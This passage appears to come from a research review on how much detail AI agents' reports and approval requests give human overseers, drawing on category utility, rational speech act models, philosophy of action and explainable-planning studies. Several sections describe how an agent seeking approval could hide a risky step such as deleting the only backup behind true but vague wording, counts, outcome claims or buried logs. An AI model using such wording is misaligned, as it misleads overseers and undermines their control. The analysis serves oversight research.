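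Gosselin and Schyns (1997), in *Debunking the Basic Level*, tested category utility more strictly by checking whether it ranked each of three levels correctly by speed. Across eight experiments, it was right for 12 of 24 levels, while two competing measures, one of them their own, were right for 20. They concluded that category utility is "strongly biased" against narrow categories. It would have needed 29 extra features for every narrow category to match the dog and bird experts in Tanaka and Taylor's study. An overseer who knows a system well is a similar kind of expert, so a report written to maximise category utility might be coarser than that overseer would like.

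*The Determinants of Basic-Level Performance* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2000) tests an alternative to category utility that counts the checks a person needs to make to categorise an object. For example, a driver looking for a pink Porsche in a car park that also contains a pink Toyota and a lime Porsche has to check both colour and shape. In one experiment, 20 students learned categories of computer-generated shapes and then confirmed whether shapes belonged to them. They took 922 milliseconds on average when one check was enough and 1,248 when they needed two, whether the category was broad or narrow. Across this and two further experiments, the model predicted all seven patterns of response times, while category utility predicted four.

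"Deletion of the only copy" is a two-check category of this sort, because the command shows that it deletes something but not whether other copies exist. However, these results concern speed, and a category that is slow to confirm can still be well worth reporting.

### The rational speech act model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the rational speech act model in 2012. Unlike category utility, it includes a particular listener and situation. It describes a speaker who wants a listener to pick out one object among several and who weighs how informative each possible word is against how much effort it takes.

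Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, set out the basic model in two steps. They first imagine a literal listener, who hears a word and divides belief equally among the objects it fits. Suppose a dalmatian, a greyhound and a squirrel are in view, and the speaker means the dalmatian. "Animal" fits all three, so the listener gives the dalmatian probability 1/3. "Dog" raises this to 1/2, and "dalmatian" raises it to 1.

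In the second step, the speaker assigns each word a utility and chooses words with a higher utility more often:

`U(word) = a × ln L(object|word) − b × cost(word)`

`P(word) ∝ exp(U(word))`

L is the literal listener's probability for the intended object, ln is the natural logarithm, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The numbers a and b set how much weight the speaker gives to informativeness and cost. With a = 1 and no cost, the speaker says "dalmatian" 55 per cent of the time, "dog" 27 per cent and "animal" 18 per cent. Raising a to 5 increases "dalmatian" to 97 per cent.

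If a shirt and a biscuit replace the other two animals, all three words identify the dalmatian with certainty, so they are equally informative and differ only in cost.

### "Animal", "dog" or "dalmatian"

Graf, Degen and colleagues tested the model in *Animal, dog, or dalmatian?* (2016) with 28 pairs of people playing an online game. Both players saw the same three pictures, but only the speaker knew which one was the target. The speaker could type anything into a chat window to help the listener choose it. Each pair played 36 rounds of interest, with targets from nine basic categories such as dogs, and the researchers varied the other two pictures. If the target was a dalmatian, those pictures might show another dog and another animal, two other animals, one other animal and an unrelated object, or two unrelated objects.

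When another dog was in view, speakers preferred the specific word. In the other three conditions they preferred "dog", even when "animal" would have been enough. Context can therefore lead people to choose a word more specific than the basic level, but they rarely choose a broader one just because less detail is needed. Degen and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate set of 58 pairs, who used broad words less than 2 per cent of the time. Even with a second dog in view, these speakers used the basic word in 28 per cent of cases, usually with added description.

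Speakers also avoided long specific words, using "chihuahua" less readily than "pug", and were more specific about objects that were unusual for their basic category. To capture this effect of typicality, Graf and colleagues replaced the true-or-false meanings of words with graded ones, based on ratings from 240 other people. A panda scored 0.75 as a typical bear and 0.98 as a typical panda bear, so "bear" is a poorer clue to a panda than it would be if its meaning were simply true or false.

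Using these ratings and the length and frequency of each word, the model made predictions that correlated with people's choices at 0.79 for individual targets and 0.96 for the four conditions. It favored basic-level words without a built-in preference for them, largely because they tend to be short and common, although it does not explain how they became so. It also predicted that people would use broad words more often than they did, and it failed on sweets, which people called "gummy bears" or "jelly beans" in every context.

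### Identifying an action and judging it

Both models cover only part of what an overseer needs to know. In the dog game, the speaker succeeds when the listener clicks on the right picture. Suppose the agent on the company's server has compressed some logs and restarted a program, and is about to delete a folder. "The deletion" is enough to identify the pending action. "The deletion of the only copy of the accounts" identifies it no better and is longer, so a speaker following the basic model would usually choose the shorter phrase. The overseer would then know which action the agent meant, but not that it was dangerous.

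If there were a second deletion, the agent would have to be more specific, just as a speaker does when there is a second dog, but it might not specify the right detail. For example, "the deletion of the backup folder" distinguishes that deletion from the deletion of a temporary folder without mentioning copies.

Graded meanings help somewhat. Degen and colleagues cite earlier work in which speakers almost always said "blue banana", even when no other banana was in sight, but never "yellow banana". Such a speaker mentions what is odd about an object, but oddness is different from harm. The speaker might describe a backup with a strange file name at greater length than an ordinary-looking backup that is irreplaceable.

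Another reason category utility misses the danger is that it counts all features equally. Corter and Gluck chose this because people's needs change. Someone looking for food needs to know whether a plant is poisonous, nutritious or tough, and over time nearly any feature of a thing may prove useful. But an overseer answering an approval request has one immediate need, to decide whether to allow the action. For that decision, knowing that a deletion frees space is far less useful than knowing that nobody can replace the data.

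### Weighting features by harm

Corter and Gluck note that it would be straightforward to give features different weights, though they have salience and general importance in mind. Setting the weights by the harm that would follow if the overseer missed a feature is an extension of the published models, and the experiments above do not test it. The formula becomes:

`CU(c) = P(c) × Σ w(f) × [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]`

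In the example of eight actions, "deletion of the only copy" overtakes "deletion" once "only copy" counts about seven times as much as each other feature. With a weight of 10, the middle level has clearly lost. The last column shows what happens if "cannot be undone" also gets a weight of 10:

| Description | Equal weights | "Only copy" × 10 | Both features × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File operation | 0.68 | 0.89 | 1.73 |
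| Deletion | 0.95 | 1.48 | 3.59 |
| Deletion of the only copy | 0.57 | 1.68 | 2.73 |

The middle level scores highest again in the last column, which seems wrong because the only change was to treat a second danger as serious. This happens because the formula adds up features one at a time. An irreversible deletion is harmless if another copy exists, so the harm depends on the combination of features. Corter and Gluck acknowledge that their measure does not explicitly account for correlations between features. A harm-weighted version would need to treat a dangerous combination, such as "destroys something irreplaceable", as a single feature.

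Rare dangers need very large weights because P(c) is so small. Suppose there are 800 actions instead of eight, including 200 deletions, and only one of those removes an only copy. "Only copy" would then need a weight of about 710 before the narrow description scored highest. When an agent already knows what it is about to do, it makes more sense to drop P(c) and ask whether a detail would change the overseer's decision.

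Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, provide the means to do this. They imagine a friend about to step into a busy street. If speakers cared only about reducing uncertainty, mentioning a passing cloud would be as good as mentioning an oncoming car. In their "combined" model, the speaker instead considers what the listener will do after each message and how good the results would be:

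`U(message) = Σ P(action|message) × R(action)`

The sum is over the listener's possible actions, and R is the reward for each. Sumers and colleagues also show that ordinary reference games cannot distinguish this kind of speaker from one who only wants to inform, because the only reward is for picking the right object. The close fit in the dog game is therefore weak evidence of how people would write for a reader with more at stake.

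Applied to approval, the model gives uneven detail. Say an overseer gains 1 by allowing a harmless deletion, loses 100 by allowing the loss of an only copy, and gets 0 by stopping either. If one deletion in 200 removes an only copy, approving an unspecified "deletion" is worth about 0.5 on average. The overseer will sensibly approve all 200, including the disastrous one, because the word covers both actions they would allow and an action they would refuse. Adding "of the only copy" to that one request turns a loss of 100 into 0. Adding "another copy exists" to the other 199 changes no decision, so the agent can leave it out. (Averaging such gains over many actions would lead to a value for a whole report format.)

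That economy works only if the agent has checked for copies every time. Otherwise a plain "deletion" could mean that a copy exists or that the agent never looked. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a philosophical paper on AI alignment, addresses a similar case by adding a rule of "consideration" to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. In its example, a careful person named Norma believes it won't rain and knows that Bob has a high-stakes decision to make. She should consider whether she would rely on her own belief if she were in Bob's position. On the server, an agent following this rule would tell the overseer that it had not looked for another copy, because someone responsible for the accounts would want to know that before approving the deletion.

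A speaker that cares about the listener's decisions may still say false things. Sumers and colleagues simulated speakers who could send true or false messages about the value of colours and shapes to a listener choosing between three objects. The combined speaker raised the listener's average reward to 1.28, compared with 0.54 for the purely informative speaker, but only 36 per cent of its messages were true. It exaggerated values to steer the listener towards good choices, and the resulting beliefs were slightly less useful to the listener in other situations. It became more truthful when it had to consider a larger set of possible choices. An agent should therefore use harm weights only to choose among true statements for its report. Otherwise, it might overstate a danger to make sure that the overseer stops.

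A worse problem arises if the agent has aims of its own. Sumers and colleagues assume a cooperative speaker who knows the true state of the world, and *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) also assumes a speaker who communicates only to be useful to the listener. An agent that training has rewarded for finishing tasks may treat approval as the reward. The same equation would then give the highest score to whichever description was most likely to get the deletion approved, and "free up disk space" might score very well. The weights would have to come from the overseer or the company instead of the agent, so someone would have to list the features that matter before the agent started work.

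## Why a true description can hide a risky step

An agent that benefits from approval can get it without lying. For example, it can describe deleting accounts as "freeing up disk space", which is true but leaves out the deletion. Philosophers have long studied how one action can have many true descriptions, and how much detail an explanation or a request for consent needs. Their arguments help explain how a true report can mislead, and they suggest a test for whether a description is detailed enough to approve. But the arguments rest mostly on invented cases, so they can't establish how often reports mislead overseers.

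### The man at the pump

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagines a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone else has poisoned the source. The people in the house lead a murderous regime, and the poisoner, who hopes that better people will take power after their deaths, has told the man at the pump about the plan. The man moves his arm up and down, works the pump, fills the cistern and poisons the household. All four descriptions are true, and for Anscombe they describe a single action. (Other philosophers count several. An overseer can ignore the dispute, since anyone who stops the arm also stops the poisoning.)

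The four descriptions form an order, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows by asking why the man does each thing. He is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water to replenish the house's supply. Many other true descriptions have no place in this order. Anscombe adds that the arm casts a shadow like a face on some rocks and that the pump clicks out a rhythm. On the company's server, the delete command also makes a light blink on the disk. The truth of a description is therefore very weak evidence that it is useful to an overseer.

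The man's arm moves the same way whether the water is clean or poisoned, so filming it from every angle would not reveal the poisoning. Speaks (2004) notes in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* that, for Anscombe, circumstances outside an action may explain why a further description applies to it. Similarly, an overseer who studies only the text of the delete command cannot tell whether running it is risky.

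The agent, too, may not know that a step is risky. In another of Anscombe's examples, reprinted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act. In the same way, an agent can know that it is deleting a backup without knowing that the backup is the only copy.

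### The accordion effect

The philosopher Joel Feinberg named the "accordion effect" in a 1965 essay. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, retells the standard example. Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul or that he killed him. The description can stretch to include consequences or shrink to leave them out, but Peter's action is the same.

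An agent can describe the same action by different consequences. After a deletion, it could report the welcome result, "I freed disk space," or the terrible one, "I destroyed the company's accounts." An overseer who asks the agent to describe actions by their consequences therefore lets the agent choose which consequence to name.

Feinberg's version of the accordion effect needs a verb that includes the consequence, as "kill" includes death. The philosopher John Atwell pointed out that a driver who runs a stop light and causes an accident has not "accidented" anyone. Michael Bratman found this dependence on language artificial, and Donald Davidson's version avoids it by holding that "an agent causes what his actions cause". Fockner defends Feinberg by arguing that he was working backwards, taking sentences apart to find the causes hidden in them, so that "Peter killed Paul" becomes "Peter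 did something that caused Paul's death".

English has a short verb, "free", for making space available, but none for leaving a company unable to prove last year's income. Reporting that consequence takes a separate clause, which an agent may well cut to keep its report short. Overseers can use Feinberg's backward method to find what was left out. "Freed" means that the agent did something that made space available, so they can ask what it did.

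Bratman also distinguishes causing someone to move his finger from moving it yourself. By the same reasoning, an agent that got a subagent to delete the folder could write, with some justification, that it had not deleted anything itself.

### Proportionality in explanation

The accordion effect shows that a description can include more or less, but not how much it should include. In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed an answer for causes, called proportionality. Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, explains it with Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon that pecks only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. "The scarlet colour caused her to peck" is too specific, because any other red would have done. "She pecked because the target had some colour or other" is too general, because she would have ignored a blue one. The proportional cause is the target's red colour,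 which is just specific enough to distinguish the targets she pecks from those she ignores.

Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* gives Yablo's more exact definition, which uses the idea of one cause "screening off" another:

`c screens off c* from e  if  (c and not c*) > e`

One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened with the first but without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would still have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. A cause is "enough" for its effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself, and "required" if no more general version screens it off. Scarlet is enough but not required, because red screens it off. Being coloured is not enough, because Sophie would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red. Red is both enough and required, which makes it proportional.

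Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober object that a cause can be too specific and still be a cause. If a machine turns both 3 and 22 into 6, and someone enters 3, then entering 3 caused the 6. Woodward accepts this and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On this view, the claim about scarlet omits the fact that other reds would also have worked, whereas the claim about any colour at all is false. Thomas Bontly suggests that proportionality is only a feature of good conversation, following Grice's maxim to say as much as the purpose requires and no more. That would matter to a theory of causation, but it doesn't matter here because a report is communication.

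An overly general causal claim can be false, so someone can refute it by showing Sophie a blue target. An overly general report of an action is more troubling because a statement like "I freed up disk space" stays true and would pass any fact-check.

Another objection is that the preference for generality has no natural stopping point. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes a version in which Sophie would also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. "A red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" covers more cases than "a red target", but hardly anyone would think it a better explanation. Some philosophers reply that a good cause must be a natural category, or that its instances must be similar. Woodward would separate causes that work by distinct pathways and that people can change independently. His reply suits reports well. Compressing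 files and deleting them both free space, but a report should distinguish between them because they work differently and an overseer can allow one and forbid the other.

Background conditions are also a problem for proportionality. Sophie would not peck at a red target if she were blindfolded, so the absence of a blindfold seems to be part of the cause. Defenders can reply that proportionality determines only how finely to describe a cause, while context determines which conditions to mention. In the server example, the absence of a second copy is such a condition. Proportionality could therefore help an agent choose between "deleted a file" and "deleted a backup folder" without prompting it to mention whether another copy exists.

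Some philosophers think that a causal claim always involves a contrast, so the right level of detail depends on the question being asked. Suppose a platform can hold 1,000 kilograms and collapses under 1,600. "The load was over 1,000 kilograms" explains why it collapsed instead of standing, but someone ordering a replacement needs to know that the load was 1,600. Similarly, "I deleted a large folder" is a good answer to a manager who asks why the disk has more room, but a poor one if the manager asks whether the company can still produce last year's accounts.

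### The same-verdict test

An overseer has to decide whether to allow an action before it happens. Replacing the effect in Yablo's theory with the overseer's verdict gives a test for approval requests. A description is detailed enough if the overseer would give the same verdict on every way of carrying it out. The verdict must be the one they would give if they knew the relevant facts. Otherwise, any description would pass when a manager approves everything unread. Once a description passes, more detail would not change the decision. This test extends the theories of causation, and the arguments for it are conceptual.

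In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people consent to a description of an act, not to the act itself. Some parents at Alder Hey Hospital in England had agreed to the removal of tissue from their children, but later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill writes that "as a point of logic the parents were right", because consent to a description does not automatically extend to everything the description covers, or to the consequences. Likewise, a manager who approves "free up disk space" has not agreed to lose the accounts. This does no harm if the manager would have approved every way of carrying out the description.

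Four of the five descriptions of the server task fail the test:

| Description | A way the manager would allow | A way the manager would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| "Maintain the server" | Install a security update | Delete the accounts |
| "Free up disk space" | Compress old log files | Delete the accounts |
| "Delete old backups" | Delete a backup that has a second copy | Delete the only copy |
| "Delete last year's backup folder, the only copy of the accounts" | Hardly any | Nearly all |
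| `rm -r /srv/backups/2025` | Run it when another copy exists | Run it when no other copy exists |

The description that mentions the only copy passes because the manager would refuse the plan however the agent carried it out. Passing means only that the manager has enough information to decide.

The danger of the bare command depends on what the folder contains and whether the contents exist elsewhere. A "way of carrying out" a description therefore has to include circumstances that the overseer doesn't know. Otherwise the bare command would seem to pass too, since there is only one way to run it. A storage engineer who already knew there was no second copy could judge the same command correctly, so whether a description passes depends on who is reading it.

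An agent also has to apply the test to its plan as a whole. Zhu and Cai point out that individually permitted calls can add up to a forbidden outcome. Suppose the accounts are stored in two places, and the agent sends two requests at once. In each, it asks to delete one copy and notes that another exists. Both notes are true when the manager reads them, but if the manager approves both requests, no copy will remain.

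An agent usually doesn't know the overseer's verdicts in advance, so it can't compute whether a description is specific enough. The manager may never have considered whether the agent should be allowed to compress logs that an auditor will want, and two managers might disagree about it. It is easier to show that a description is too vague, because the agent only has to find one way of carrying it out that the manager would probably allow and another that they would probably refuse. Before sending a request, an agent could look for the worst action the wording covers, then either rule that action out or say that it is part of the plan.

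Taken literally, the test is too strict, because almost any description covers some freakish case. Theories of causation have the same difficulty. A red target could throw off a particle that killed the pigeon before it pecked, and one solution is to exclude such abnormal cases. Overseers can't exclude every unusual case, though, because risky steps are often unusual. In the earlier example, one deletion in 200 removed something that had no other copy. A probabilistic version of proportionality counts a cause as too general to the extent that it makes the effect unlikely. If the effect is the manager's informed approval, "deletion" leads to it 199 times out of 200, so it hardly seems too general. It makes more sense to decide which cases to ignore by how much harm they would do and how easily the agent could check for them. An agent can reasonably ignore a freak hardware fault that no search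 would reveal, but not the possibility that a folder of accounts has no second copy.

O'Neill would resist trying to solve the problem by adding ever more detail. A description can always be extended, and Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that more specific consent is not always ethically better. O'Neill proposes giving patients a limited amount of accurate information, easy access to more, and the right to withdraw their consent. Similar layers would help an agent that can't predict what its overseer cares about. But readers open the next layer only if they have a reason to, and "free up disk space" gives them none. Withdrawing consent also can't undo a permanent loss. O'Neill remarks that nobody can put her appendix back once a surgeon has removed it, and nobody can restore a deleted folder that has no copy. Facts about permanent loss therefore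 belong in the first layer.

### Five ways a step disappears

The deletion can disappear from an overseer's view in at least five ways:

| What happens to the deletion | What the manager might read |
|---|---|
| A broader step absorbs it | "Reorganised the backup storage" |
| Its purpose replaces it | "Made room for tonight's database export" |
| A count merges it with other steps | "Removed 212 unneeded items" |
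| A claimed outcome replaces it | "The disk problem is fixed and all services are running" |
| Other details bury it | Three hundred commands, with the deletion at number 214 |

A manager who reads that the agent reorganised storage or made room can ask how it did so, but must first suspect that the description leaves something out.

Counts are harder to question because they look precise. "212 items" could mean 211 temporary files and one folder of accounts, and a reader couldn't tell from the number that one item is unlike the rest. "Unneeded" is also the agent's own judgement. The same-verdict test suggests that an agent should count together only actions that would receive the same verdict, and list any others separately. A measure of omission that checks whether the report refers to each logged action could miss this problem, because "removed 212 items" does refer to the deletion.

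When an agent reports only an outcome, the overseer hears whether the task worked but not what the agent did. Suppose an agent deletes last year's accounts and reports that all the services are running. The report may well be true, because none of the services uses those accounts, and nobody will notice the loss until an auditor asks for them. A claimed outcome can also be false, and researchers have tested AI models separately for that fault.

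A list of commands can pass the same-verdict test in principle even when the deletion is easy to miss. If the agent had added "only copy of the accounts" beside command 214, the list would pass, but a manager who stopped reading at command 90 would approve it without seeing the warning. The agent needs to move the warning to the top.

### Compression and deliberate wording

An agent could use any of these wordings simply to keep a report short, but people also use such wordings to conceal what they leave out. God and the Good Life, a philosophy teaching project at the University of Notre Dame, gives the example of saying that a bombing will cause "significant collateral damage" when it will kill innocent people.

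Anscombe considers a man who knows the water he is pumping is poisoned but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by stating them. She also notes that a person who claims not to have known what they were doing may be lying. An agent's explanation of its own wording deserves the same caution.

Suppose three agents each write, "I freed disk space by removing old backups." The first never looked for a second copy. The second looked, found none, and left this out because the manager had asked for a one-line report. The third also found none, but left it out because it expected the manager to object. The sentence gives the manager no way to distinguish these cases. The action log would show which agents searched, but the log alone would not show why two of them left out the result.

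A pattern across many reports would be better evidence. An agent that describes harmless steps precisely and dangerous ones vaguely may be hiding something, or it may have picked up the human habit of describing easy actions by their purpose. It would be more informative to give the agent the same task under a strict overseer and a lenient one. If the agent mentioned the copy only to the lenient overseer, brevity would be a poor explanation for the omission. Even then, the agent might not have planned to deceive anyone, because training that rewarded approval could have favoured such wordings.

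An overseer can reject a vague request without knowing why it is vague. O'Neill argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that when a description is "economical with the truth", consent to it may not justify the act. That holds whether the writer was hiding something or saving space. The motive matters more for what the overseer does next. If the overseer tells the agent to mention every deletion, an agent that was only being brief will probably improve, but one that wants to avoid a refusal can comply and still be vague, for example by reporting that it deleted "some old files".

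## Studies of plans explained at different levels

In automated planning, a branch of AI, a program works out a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers in this field have tested how much detail people need when a program explains its plan or tells them how to carry one out. Participants worked with whole plans, so these studies are closer to an overseer's work than experiments on how people name objects such as chairs. But the researchers mostly measured how quickly people finished a task, how hard it felt and how much they liked the text. Only one study included odd actions for people to notice, and its results don't show whether they noticed the right ones.

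### Why one plan is better than another

In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people four puzzles and the best solution to each. They then added a constraint that made the best solution impossible, and asked why the new plan was worse or why no plan worked. They asked two such questions per puzzle and collected 160 explanations of 7 to 88 words.

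The study examined whether people use abstractions to explain why one plan is better than another. Here, an abstraction is a version of the problem with a restriction removed. Every plan that worked before still works, and some new ones may too. If the two plans become equally good once the restriction is removed, the restriction caused the difference in quality.

In one puzzle, a driver has to take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. The drive takes 10 minutes from the depot to the grocer, 15 from the grocer to the butcher, and 20 from the depot to the butcher over a bridge. The meat spoils after more than 21 minutes without refrigeration. With a refrigerated truck, the driver visits the grocer and then the butcher, which takes 25 minutes. With an unrefrigerated truck, the meat would spoil on that route, so the driver has to cross the bridge to the butcher first and then visit the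 grocer, which takes 35 minutes.

Krarup and colleagues score an abstraction in two ways, which in words are:

`convergence = 1 − (gap between the plans afterwards ÷ gap before)`

`perturbation = change in the original plan's cost ÷ its cost before`

If meat never spoiled, both trucks could take the 25-minute route. The gap would fall from ten minutes to zero, so convergence would be 1, meaning that spoilage explains the whole difference. The refrigerated truck's plan would stay the same, so perturbation would be 0.

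The other question about this puzzle was why a large unrefrigerated truck can't do the job at all. The bridge has a weight limit, so this truck would have to go past the grocer, and the meat would spoil on the way. The most common reason, given in 16 explanations, was that the truck is too heavy. But removing the weight limit would only let the truck make the 35-minute trip, which is still slower than the original plan, so "too heavy" is a partial explanation, while the lack of refrigeration is a complete one.

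Of the 160 explanations, 151 (94 per cent) matched at least one abstraction of the problem. This figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers took whatever reason a person gave and removed the matching property from the puzzle. Almost any explanation that cited a fact about the puzzle would therefore count as a match.

The accuracy of the reasons is more informative. Of the 265 abstractions in the explanations, 159 (60 per cent) removed the difference completely, 58 (22 per cent) removed part of it, and 48 (18 per cent) were irrelevant. Many of the irrelevant ones came from a puzzle about a satellite with two cameras. People blamed the delay on the time needed to switch on, calibrate and switch off the extra camera. The satellite does take those steps, but they add no time because it can do them alongside other work. A reader who checked such an explanation against the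 plan would find every step it mentions and might well believe it.

An agent that imitates human explanations may pick up this habit. A planning program can avoid it by removing the restriction, planning again and checking whether the gap closes, because it has a complete model of the puzzle. An agent on a company's server can't run this check because it has no complete model of its environment.

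In all four puzzles, faster plans counted as better. By that standard, deleting the accounts could easily beat compressing thousands of log files, and even a flawless explanation of that choice would mention only the time saved. Krarup and colleagues allow a plan's cost to include risk, but an explanation can use that risk only if someone has included it in the cost.

### The least detail that answers a question

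A reader who disagrees with a plan often has an alternative in mind, which is a clue to what they don't know. In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018), Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati developed a method that uses this clue to choose how much to explain. They extended the method and tested its main assumption on people in *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior* (2021).

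Their example is a Mars rover that plans to drive to its lander, recharge, drive to a rock and take a sample. It can sample rock only when its battery is above 75 per cent. The method works as follows:

1. The rover starts from its own full model of the task, which lists the facts it tracks, what each action requires and what each action changes.
2. It builds simpler models by deleting facts. Without "battery above 75 per cent", for example, the rover seems able to sample rock at any time. Together the models form a lattice, a branching structure with the full model at the bottom and the most ignorant models at the top.
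3. It assumes that the reader's understanding matches one of these models, without knowing which.
4. The reader asks, "Why not drive straight to the rock?" That plan must work in the reader's model, or they wouldn't have suggested it. The rover can therefore rule out every model in which it fails.
5. The rover takes the most ignorant models that remain and searches for the cheapest set of facts that makes the reader's plan fail in all of them.

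With the last step, the rover doesn't need to find out exactly what the reader knows, because an answer that works for the least informed reader also works for anyone who knows more. Here the answer is that sampling needs a battery above 75 per cent. An engineer who already knew this might ask why the rover doesn't charge from its solar panels on the way, and the rover would answer that the panels are not active. In a demonstration with a real robot putting away groceries, a novice asks why the robot needs help with a jar of sugar, and the robot explains that it can't reach the shelf. When an expert suggests a particular grip, the robot explains that its arm would hit the table.

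The cost of an explanation is the number of changes it makes to the reader's model. Finding the cheapest explanation is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also use a shortcut that repeatedly picks the fact with the lowest value of:

`cost of explaining the fact ÷ number of unanswered alternatives it defeats`

They tried both methods on 30 problems in each of five standard planning domains. For rover problems in which the reader proposed four alternatives, an exact search took 204 seconds on average and found explanations with 10.9 changes. The shortcut took 49 seconds and found explanations with 11.4 changes, whereas explaining everything would have required 193 changes. The reduction in changes was much smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where the best explanation still needed 136 of 221 changes.

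In the user test, 28 students played a version of Sokoban without knowing its rules. Whenever they tried an impossible move, half of them saw an explanation with the complete rules and the current state of the game. The other half saw a simplified version, which grew if they kept failing. The simplified group finished in 163.5 seconds on average, compared with 200.9 for the others, and rated their workload at 8.4 instead of 10.1 on a 20-point scale. With 14 people per group, this is modest evidence that less detail is easier to work with. The test doesn't show whether the search for the least demanding explanation finds the right detail, because the program skipped that search and chose a fact at random from those that had made the move fail.

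A more basic problem for an overseer is that the method searches only for facts that count against the reader's plan, so it can leave out facts that count against the agent's. Suppose the company's manager reads that the agent plans to delete old backups, and asks, "Why not compress the log files instead?" The agent replies that compression would free too little space. That single fact rules out the manager's alternative, so the search ends and the agent never mentions the missing second copy.

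The same method could work in reverse, searching for a fact that would make the reader reject the agent's own plan. This could compute the same-verdict test, though Sreedharan and colleagues don't try it. The search would still miss anything absent from the agent's own model.

The method also depends on the reader asking questions. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, put language models between the user and a planning program so that people could ask about conflicts between goals in ordinary words. For example, a parent who asks how to find time to cook dinner might learn that they would have to cancel a child's sports match. In a pilot study, people without training often struggled to think of questions. They asked only a narrow range and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended, so the researchers added a component that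 suggests questions. A manager who has read only "free up disk space" would have even less to base questions on.

### Building a bridge from instructions

People who follow instructions reveal quickly whether they have understood them. Köhn, Wichlacz and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction*, had a program guide players of the computer game Minecraft through building a small bridge or house. One version of the program described every block. Another named whole parts, as in "build a railing". A mixed version, called teaching, explained each kind of part block by block the first time and used its name afterwards. Between 20 and 25 people played under each condition, and those who finished averaged:

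| Measure | Block by block | Teaching | Whole parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, total seconds | 177 | 173 | 276 |
| Bridge, mistakes | 18.5 | 18.6 | 36.9 |
| Bridge, rating of instructions (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| First railing, seconds | 49 | 44 | 130 |
| Second railing, seconds | 38 | 18 | 13 |
| House, total seconds | 172 | 240 | 244 |
| Four walls of the house, seconds | 97 | 102 | 76 |
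| First two rows of the roof, seconds | 53 | 110 | 155 |

The bridge's railings had an unusual shape, so people told to "build a railing" had to guess what it looked like. Once they had built one, the name was enough, and block-by-block instructions slowed them down. Walls were familiar, so people took about as long with the short instructions as with block-by-block ones on the first wall (53 seconds against 52), and were faster with the short instructions on each of the other three.

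A badly written sentence can make a level of abstraction seem worse than it is, as happened with the roof of the house. In its instruction for a row of blocks, the program put the direction, the length and the end point ("the top of the back right corner of the previous wall") into a single phrase. The instruction was correct but very hard to follow, and it made both versions that used it look worse overall. A comparison of short and long reports from agents could likewise test the wording instead of the level.

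In Köhn and colleagues' study, participants' ratings also did not reflect their performance. Participants rated the block-by-block bridge instructions about the same as the instructions that named whole parts, even though they made twice as many mistakes and took over a minute and a half longer with the whole-part instructions.

An agent could use the teaching strategy in a long report by explaining once that a "spare backup" is a folder whose contents it has also found in a second place, then reporting that it deleted twelve spare backups. This would be shorter than explaining each folder separately and more informative for the manager than calling them "old backups". The manager can rely on the label only if the agent checks every folder before applying it. The Minecraft program pointed out each misplaced block immediately, so players soon learned when they had misunderstood, but an overseer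 who misunderstands a report may not find out until an audit.

### An earthquake and three odd actions

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020), in *Are We On The Same Page?*, came closer to testing whether readers question a bad step. Participants played someone trapped in an office building after an earthquake, while a robot explained the way out. The robot could give a broad explanation, such as a power cut, or narrower ones about broken glass or a fire. It learned which level to use from examples of expert behaviour, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It started with the broad explanation and added detail only where the person needed it.

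After each explanation, participants predicted the robot's next action. The researchers kept 54 responses after excluding people who failed a comprehension check or took more than four minutes. The new method matched 51 of these responses, or 94 per cent, compared with 87 and 78 per cent for two earlier methods whose explanations had no hierarchy. It needed an average of 4.3 explanations per scenario, while the earlier methods needed about nine.

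The researchers had inserted 3 random actions among the 36 so that participants would have something to question. Participants questioned an average of 3.2 actions with the new method, and 4.7 and 7.2 with the others. The first figure is encouragingly close to three, but the paper compares only totals, and someone who questioned three sensible actions and accepted all three random ones would also score three. Judging an overseer requires knowing how many bad actions they caught and how many good ones they stopped. The random actions were also merely out of place, whereas a harmful action can look normal, such as deleting a large folder when the task is to clear a disk.

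### Explanations written from an agent's log

More recent systems start from the log instead of a formal model of the task. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) covers an older type of agent, whose program stores its beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. It proposes a different level of explanation for each of three kinds of reader. Developers would see events in the programming language, designers beliefs, goals and intentions, and users events described in terms of their own work. Rules combine lower-level events into higher-level ones, and within each level the system links an event to its cause. A designer who asks about an action might learn that it came from a new intention, which came from a new goal.

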